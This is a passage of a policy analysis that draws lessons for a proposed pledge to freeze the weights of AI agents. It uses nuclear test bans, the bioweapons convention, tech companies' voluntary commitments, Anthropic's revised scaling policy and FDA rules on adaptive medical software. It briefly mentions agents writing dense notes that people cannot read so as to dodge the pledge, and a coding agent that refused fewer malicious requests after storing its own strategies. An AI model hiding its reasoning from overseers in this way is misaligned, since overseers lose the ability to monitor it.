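Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how this alarm led to a halt in testing. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the air down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same.

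The halt began that November without a treaty. Each government stated its own policy while negotiators worked on a text. All three had hurried through extra tests in September and October. A frozen-weights pledge with a start date could similarly tempt companies to rush out learning agents before that date, especially if it let them keep any already on sale.

In 1959 Eisenhower extended the halt by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. After that he declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. The halt then had no end date and no inspectors, and the armed forces on both sides wanted to test again.

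France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that a member of the Western alliance was still testing. France was far behind both superpowers, so its tests hardly changed the balance between them, but they gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume its own. A small AI company outside a pledge could likewise give a large signatory an excuse to leave.

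### The argument over inspections

Tests in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect. A small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over such visits. It later dropped that demand but would accept only a few visits a year.

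The United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, a single hidden test would have had a 20 percent chance of a visit, and a series of five would have had about a two-thirds chance of at least one. With the three inspections that the Soviet Union usually offered, the chances would have been 3 percent and about 14 percent. Inspectors could have improved these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors. The United States later lowered its request to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

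Eisenhower hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society to outside observers, besides catching cheats. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. An AI company that had kept its promise might also turn inspectors away, because they could learn how much or how little progress its research had made.

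American officials disagreed about how good the checks had to be. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, would have settled for an imperfect system that made cheating too risky to be worthwhile, but conservative senators insisted on a foolproof one. New American data then suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. That conclusion was wrong, but it set the talks back.

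### Two weeks from breach to response

On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. Four days later President Kennedy ordered American tests to resume, and the first took place underground in Nevada on September 15, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries tested more than 200 weapons.

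Monitoring could hardly have worked better, and it made no difference. The earlier condition for keeping a promise, dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), shows why. If rivals respond at once, k is zero and dᵏ is 1, and the condition reduces to:

> R ≥ P

Each side then keeps its promise as long as it would rather both sides held back than both broke out. By the summer of 1961 Khrushchev apparently no longer preferred that. He blamed Western threats of war over Germany for his decision to resume testing, and the Soviet military had been pressing him to do so. An AI company might also stop preferring mutual restraint if it expected its learning agents to win customers even after every rival had released its own. Better monitoring would give rivals earlier notice, but it would not change the company's preference.

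The Soviet Union also gained a head start. Kennedy complained that it had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", and the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring. The halt had covered explosions but not preparations for them. A frozen-weights pledge would similarly cover deployment but not research, so rivals that had done less research on learning agents might need months to respond to a breach, even if they saw it on the first day.

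### A treaty for the tests that others could see

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager for an agreement, but they still could not settle the terms of inspections. The treaty they signed with Britain on August 5, 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country could monitor with its own instruments. It left underground tests legal because monitoring them would have required inspections.

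The treaty did a lot of good by ending the three countries' tests in the atmosphere, though France and China, which refused to sign, carried on for years. Burr and Montford cite a government study suggesting that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The signatories moved their tests underground, at greater expense, and about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place there.

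AI companies would probably be drawn to a similar bargain, a pledge that covered only their public agents. It would protect customers from an agent that drifted, but the companies could keep competing by using learning agents internally.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons instead of banning them. It then waited years for US Senate approval amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Estimates of a distant explosion's size depend on the rock around it, so a test just under the limit could look like a breach. The dispute eased after 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. A pledge that let deployed agents update within a limit would invite similar arguments about measurement.

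### The halt since 1992

The current pause in nuclear testing has lasted much longer than the first. The United States has observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992. In September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly voted 158 to 3 to approve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification.

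The treaty's monitoring network is running anyway. By February 2026 it had 307 of a planned 337 facilities. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the underground threshold that the Geneva scientists gave in 1958. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

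Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, notes in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) that countries carried out more than 2,000 tests in the fifty years before the treaty and have announced fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. He credits verification for the change. He probably gives it too much credit, since the United States stopped testing before the network existed and the Cold War had just ended.

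The countries with the most experience also had the least to learn from further tests. The United States carried out more than half of those 2,000 explosions. Losey's *Experts* (2025), an article in Defense News, reports that specialists expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes full tests, and to use the chance to catch up. On that view, the United States does better if everyone holds back, so it is in something like an assurance game, where monitoring helps each country see that the others haven't resumed testing. The equivalent among AI companies would be a leader whose frozen agents sold well and which feared that deploying learning agents would help its rivals more than it would help the leader.

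### Two small tremors

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought the president meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions.

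In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference that the president had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. In the speech, which the United States circulated in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he accused China of exploding a nuclear device on June 22, 2020. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

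The monitoring network recorded two tremors in the region that day, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said they were far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from the network's data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

DiNanno said China had used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a National Academies estimate that this could reduce the apparent size of an explosion in rock by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 300 tonnes would look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tonnes. Seismologists can sometimes recognise explosions that small near a known test site if they have records of earlier tests for comparison, but in this case the evidence was not good enough.

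The treaty provides for inspectors to visit the site in such disputes, but only once it is in force. Because it is not, nobody can now settle the question, and the United States has used an unresolved suspicion to justify a threat to resume testing. An AI company could likewise threaten to abandon its promise if an output test showed that a rival's agent had changed and the rival refused to explain why.

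The threat had not led to an American nuclear explosion by the autumn of 2026. On September 10, Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps towards one that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. On September 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, set off ordinary explosives in a Nevada tunnel. The NNSA (2026) said it did this to get better at detecting decoupled tests. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration was pressing China for such visits.

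Such visits were an old idea. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups urged the nuclear powers to adopt confidence-building measures at their test sites, and some governments dismissed the proposal as premature. When companies sign a pledge, they would do well to agree on how to investigate an unexplained alarm, because each side has more reason to refuse after an accusation.

### A germ-weapons ban without inspectors

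President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The country lost little by doing so, because germ weapons were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and it already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Officials also worried that a successful American programme would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

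The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a country is complying therefore depends partly on its purpose, which is hard to see from outside because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

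The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its germ-weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that scientists there hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The lack of inspections therefore made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat and left the United States unable to prove that it had stopped.

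The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected a nearby military laboratory. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. Meselson later led a team to the city and reported in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

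Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British officials confronted the Soviet leadership in private and visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. By the time Pasechnik exposed the programme, the Soviet Union had been breaking the convention for 14 years, far longer than any of the limits in the game theory examples.

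Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet germ weapons programme. UN inspectors had unusually wide powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, yet Iraq did not admit to making germ weapons until 1995. Inspections would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide, but they might have missed a small one.

Countries tried to add checks to the convention in the 1990s. After six years of talks, they had a draft protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. It argued that the visits would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. AI companies could make both objections to inspections of their internal agents, and both would have some merit.

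### Comparing companies with states

The Soviet Union is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. In the same decades, the same government stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which others would have noticed, but secretly made germ weapons, which they probably wouldn't have. However, the 1963 treaty still allowed underground testing, so the Soviet military could get most of what it wanted, while the convention banned germ weapons entirely. The Soviets may have kept the test ban partly because they had an alternative. A frozen-weights pledge would also leave companies with alternatives, which should make it easier to keep.

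Weight updates are harder to observe than nuclear tests, and small breaches may also matter more. A National Academies report cited by Liang suggests that tests under 100 tonnes are useful mainly for checking safety and for simple low-yield devices, so the tests that are easiest to hide are also less useful. With AI, a small, hard-to-detect adapter can hold much of what an agent has learned about a customer.

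An AI company would probably find it harder to keep a secret than the Soviet Union did. Its engineers can resign, join a rival or talk to a reporter without having to defect from a police state. But a company could run a learning agent with a small team, while Biopreparat needed whole institutes.

DiNanno's speech quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who asked in 1961 what happens after someone detects a violation. Iklé argued that the consequences matter most because they decide whether the violator gains in the end. The United States suspected a Soviet breach in 1979 and could do little about it. Companies, unlike states, answer to governments, so a government could force an AI company to open its records and fine it for breaking the rules. A voluntary pledge would not give anyone that power unless the companies put it in a contract or a legislature made it law.

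## How technology companies have kept promises to hold back

Technology companies have often promised to hold something back, usually with no treaty or regulator to enforce the promise. Their record is a better guide to whether AI companies would keep a frozen-weights pledge than that of biologists or governments, because technology companies had products to sell and rivals who might sell them first.

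### Facial recognition

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a tool that could identify people from photographs and had decided not to release it. Such a tool could let anyone with a phone learn the name of a stranger in the street. Google said it already had this capability, unlike the scientists who accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research long before they could grow embryos for that long.

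The start-up Clearview AI later built much the same thing, collecting billions of photographs from public websites and letting police search them by face. Hundreds of law enforcement agencies had used its tool by the time The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Google may have delayed face search by holding back, but it is hard to tell by how much because the technology worked far less well in 2011. Google could not prevent face search, because a small company could gather the same public photographs without its help. Open-weight models could give outsiders a similar start on building agents that keep learning.

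In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three larger suppliers pulled back within days of one another, on quite different terms.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Selling general-purpose facial recognition | No end date |
| Amazon | Police use of its Rekognition service | One year, which it later extended indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Until the US has a national law on the technology |

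IBM's promise was the broadest, but the meaning of "general-purpose" could be disputed. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had taken a contract for a British government biometrics system that included face matching. IBM replied that this was not the kind of product it had given up. Amazon and Microsoft made the longest-lasting promises here, as neither is known to have lifted its restrictions. Their promises were also narrow, since each company stopped selling to one type of customer and could still sell to others. Outsiders rarely see contracts with police forces, so they cannot easily confirm that either company has kept its word.

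In November 2021 Meta shut down the Facebook system that recognised people in users' photographs and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It did not promise to give up facial recognition for good, and it returned to the technology in 2024, when it began testing it to detect advertisements that misused celebrities' faces.

In June 2026 *WIRED* examined the app that works with Meta's smart glasses and found code for a feature called NameTag, apparently designed to identify people the wearer sees. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) says that the feature did not seem to be switched on and that Meta said it was only exploring the idea. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed it a day after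 *WIRED* found it. A month later Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was still considering several uses, including a tool for people with impaired sight (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

Meta had added core parts of NameTag as early as January, so outsiders took about five months to find code on their own phones. Code for a learning agent would normally run on the company's servers, where a reporter could not read it. Meta did not break a promise by preparing the feature, and a company that signed a frozen-weights pledge could likewise prepare a learning agent without breaking the pledge.

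### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights from theft and labelling audio and images made by AI. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

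Nearly all of these were promises to do something rather than to hold back. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies did not explain how safety test results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore test a model, find a serious danger and release it anyway without clearly breaking its promise.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using wording from the original text. A company earned a point for each item if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met that item. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team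 settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies.

The weakest result was for protecting weights. Companies had promised to limit access to them, store them securely and watch for threats from their own staff. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent in one place, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.)

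A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they did, and describing security measures in detail could help thieves. A frozen-weights pledge could avoid part of this problem, because a company can safely publish a hash of its weights.

Some of the high scores were too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of them made no models that produced either. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

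Companies did best on items that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let a federal institute test their models directly. The study cannot show how much of the good behaviour would have happened without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they changed as a result.

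They also found that the promise to protect weights did not suit every signatory, because some of the companies mostly did not develop models. A frozen-weights pledge could have the same problem, and a long list of signatories would mean little if most of them could not build an agent that learns.

### What the Seoul signatories delivered

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. The deadline was a summit in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published such policies by December 2025.

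These policies come closer to promises to hold back. Nine of the 12 companies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Meta, for instance, wrote that it would stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk that the company could not reduce. All 12 companies also explained how they might revise their policies, so a company could change its conditions without breaking its Seoul promise, which was to have a policy.

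### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the promise to hold back in it has changed over time. In September 2023, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities (Anthropic, 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

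The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it made catastrophic misuse of AI substantially more likely. Anthropic would then need stronger protection against theft before training the model further, and stronger protection against misuse before releasing it.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave little weight to what rivals were doing. Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's change log and a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, show that later versions gave the company more freedom.

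| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 | It drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | It no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights |
| February 2026 | It drops the general promise to pause |
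| April 2026 | It adds that it may consider pausing in cases the new policy does not cover |

In the same month as the change on insiders, Anthropic used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. It argued that this level didn't require protection against insiders, since people were more likely to misuse a model through the company's public service than by stealing it. That may be right, but Anthropic was deciding how demanding its own standard should be just when it had to meet that standard.

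The promise did have an effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something like it Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal and made one senior person responsible for meeting it. Karnofsky is an insider defending the policy's record, but he also says the benefits may not have justified all the effort.

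The next levels would have been much harder to meet. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood them to require protection against government-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well need that protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

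Anthropic rewrote the policy before that happened. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company would do itself from what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic wrote about the stricter industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

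Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when people most want a company to be careful. The July 2026 version adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

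The change also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' systems already pose similar risks, which reverses its earlier position. If that argument is a major part of the justification, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many informed outsiders think it did. Karnofsky replies that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund similarly say that the company let people believe the pause was binding while the exception for rivals was in a footnote. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have paused,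 though Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely.

A company that signed a frozen-weights pledge could likewise revise the pledge shortly before a learning agent was ready to sell, and it would have no breaches on its record.

### Vague thresholds and rigid rules

Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic (2026) also found it hard to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to need the next level of safeguards. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

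This uncertainty weakened the promise. A company that would have to stop work if it crossed a line has a reason to conclude that it has not done so. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the justifications for the new policy.

A frozen-weights pledge would depend much less on that kind of judgement, because a company can check whether a file of weights has changed without deciding how dangerous the model is. Judging whether to end the pledge would be harder, because companies would need evidence that learning agents were safe, and a study that followed such agents for months might be out of date by the time it finished.

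Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises applies more directly to a frozen-weights pledge. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Engineers might, for example, keep the weights frozen but have agents write dense notes that people could not read. A rule can also draw effort away from less visible work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights led it to neglect ordinary security improvements.

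### Whether a lone promise gives ground to rivals

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger to the world depends on every leading developer. It argues that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reports.

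Other companies have changed their promises to account for rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

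In February 2025, Google removed a much older promise from its AI principles. It had pledged in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was global competition to lead in AI and that democracies should lead. The pledge had lasted more than six years, during which military interest in AI grew a great deal.

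The defence has some force, because one company's pause would do little good if a less careful rival quickly took its place. But it depends on the company really being more careful than its rivals. Almost any leading developer can believe that of itself, so they could all continue on the grounds that the others might be worse.

The AI Monitor, in *The Voluntary Brake*, accepts that a careful company may lose ground by stopping alone, but concludes that a company that gains by continuing should not be the only one to decide whether to stop. It therefore treats Anthropic's reasoning as an argument more for outside enforcement than for weaker promises. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best way to apply its recommendations would be for outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation.

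They also argue that a pause could help by getting attention. If a company gave up revenue because it thought its models were too dangerous, governments could hardly dismiss that as marketing. Karnofsky doubts this would work while the evidence of danger is unclear, because people would probably think the company was raising a false alarm. The disagreement is partly about timing, since he accepts that pausing as a warning might one day be the best option.

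Competition from rivals is a weaker defence for refusing a frozen-weights pledge than for refusing a general pause, because a signatory could stay at the front of the field by improving its systems in ways the pledge allows. A company that refused to sign and blamed its rivals would need to explain what it expected to lose by signing.

### The 2026 calls for joint limits

During 2026 people inside the AI companies began to ask for limits that would bind everyone. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

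Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

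Such a law would solve some of the problems that weakened the voluntary policies. Rivals would face the same rules, and a company could not rewrite them on its own. Evaluators inside the company could also look for agents that learn from internal work.

The waiting period would be harder to apply to those agents because it depends on a stronger model arriving at a recognisable moment. An agent whose weights changed every day might become much stronger over several months without any single update large enough to trigger it. Lawmakers could deal with this by measuring the total change since the last tested version, or by requiring companies to freeze the weights of any model that helps with AI research.

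Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are meant to control. The administration had already made a similar complaint about the industry's request for an antitrust exemption.

The charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than others. A large company can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, but a small one might not. By contrast, the waiting period and the power to block risky training would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting developers whose models are well behind the leading ones.

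### Promises that survived

Companies have mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice or covered only a small part of their business. Amazon and Microsoft could stop selling facial recognition to American police and still sell their other cloud services. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for safeguards it did not know how to build, but kept the safeguards it had already built. Companies were less likely to keep broader promises once these got in the way of something valuable, as Google's weapons pledge did. These are only a few well-known cases, and nobody can know what the companies would have done without competition, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

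Some promises have also lasted by becoming law. The safety policies that companies began publishing voluntarily in 2023 helped shape California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a policy. A company that included a frozen-weights pledge in its legally required policy might therefore face penalties for breaking it. Companies can avoid this by keeping their more ambitious promises outside that policy. Anthropic, for instance, has a separate document for its legal obligations and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

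Even without a law, companies could make a promise harder to abandon suddenly. Anthropic's policy lets it publish a new version on the day the changes take effect, so rivals may have no warning. A frozen-weights pledge could require companies to give six months' public notice before withdrawing from it or weakening it. Rivals could use that time to prepare their own learning agents, which would take away much of the advantage of leaving first. Customers, employees and legislators would also have time to object.

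## Medicine, aviation and EU law, where learning in use is already restricted

An AI company can rewrite its own promises, but a medical software maker usually can't decide for itself whether its product may keep learning. A regulator must authorise the product before it goes on sale, and can act against the maker if the product changes without permission. Medicine therefore gives some idea of how a frozen-weights pledge might work if an outsider enforced it.

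### Locked and adaptive medical software

In 2019 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, distinguished two kinds of algorithm in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm doesn't change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one answer in March and another in June. The products the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked, and a maker would probably have to apply again to change one significantly.

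This definition is stricter than the pledge because it depends on what the software does, regardless of where it stores what it has learned. An agent that kept notes about its patients would not be locked, even if its weights never changed. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had saved its own strategies as text, which suggests that the FDA's broader test has some merit.

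The FDA also proposed predetermined change control plans to avoid repeated applications, and Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the maker lists the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks the changes could bring separately and together. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. A maker that departs from the plan will generally be selling a device that the law treats as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have the device seized or seek a court order.

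The guidance also covers software that updates itself without human involvement. At a January 2025 webinar, recorded in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that automatic updates add complexity and that makers should consider setting clear boundaries for them. They also advised makers to include in a plan only a few specific changes that they could test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

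### How Fibresolve changed under its plan

Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe an update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Some of them are affiliated with IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

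Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 added a second model that also used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The developers trained it on the same patients as version 1, then tested both versions on 300 other patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
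| Share of patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set the pass mark in advance, requiring the developers to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Version 2 passed easily. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, so the difference could be due to chance, and the test does not show that version 2 is better. The product uses version 1 instead when a patient's lung capacity value is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300.

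An AI company could borrow most of this procedure. It could state what may change, keep its test questions out of the training data, choose the pass mark before seeing the results, and keep the last tested version ready to restore. Choosing what to test would be the hard part. Fibresolve gives one answer, which doctors can compare with a known diagnosis, but an agent that writes code, answers email and spends money can go wrong in far more ways than a short plan could list.

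A ten-point margin would also be risky if each version were compared only with the one before it. With a large enough test, five updates that each lost four points could all pass, leaving the product 20 points worse. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues avoided this by comparing version 2 with the version that the FDA had authorised. A pledge that allowed tested updates should require the same kind of comparison.

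Frequent updates would also give bad versions more chances to pass. The statistical test would pass a version exactly ten points worse about 5 percent of the time. That may be tolerable for a product that changes every year or two, but Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce about 1,750 versions a year. If one in a hundred were that bad and Cursor used the same test, it would release nearly one bad version a year. The FDA also asks makers how they will keep developers from learning too much about test data they reuse. A company that retested its model every five hours would face this problem much sooner than IMVARIA.

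### Whether any medical device learns in use

In November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI devices, Healthcare Dive reported. There appears to be no public record of the agency authorising one since then. According to *AEGIS*, an article on monitoring medical AI, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and such devices are generally locked once they reach the market.

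That month the FDA added a regulatory category for medical imaging software that has a change control plan. The category is based on a Caption Health product, authorised in 2023, that estimates how well the heart pumps. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires makers to give users a version history and explain how they will announce changes. Users can therefore see which version they have, even in a category designed for software that changes.

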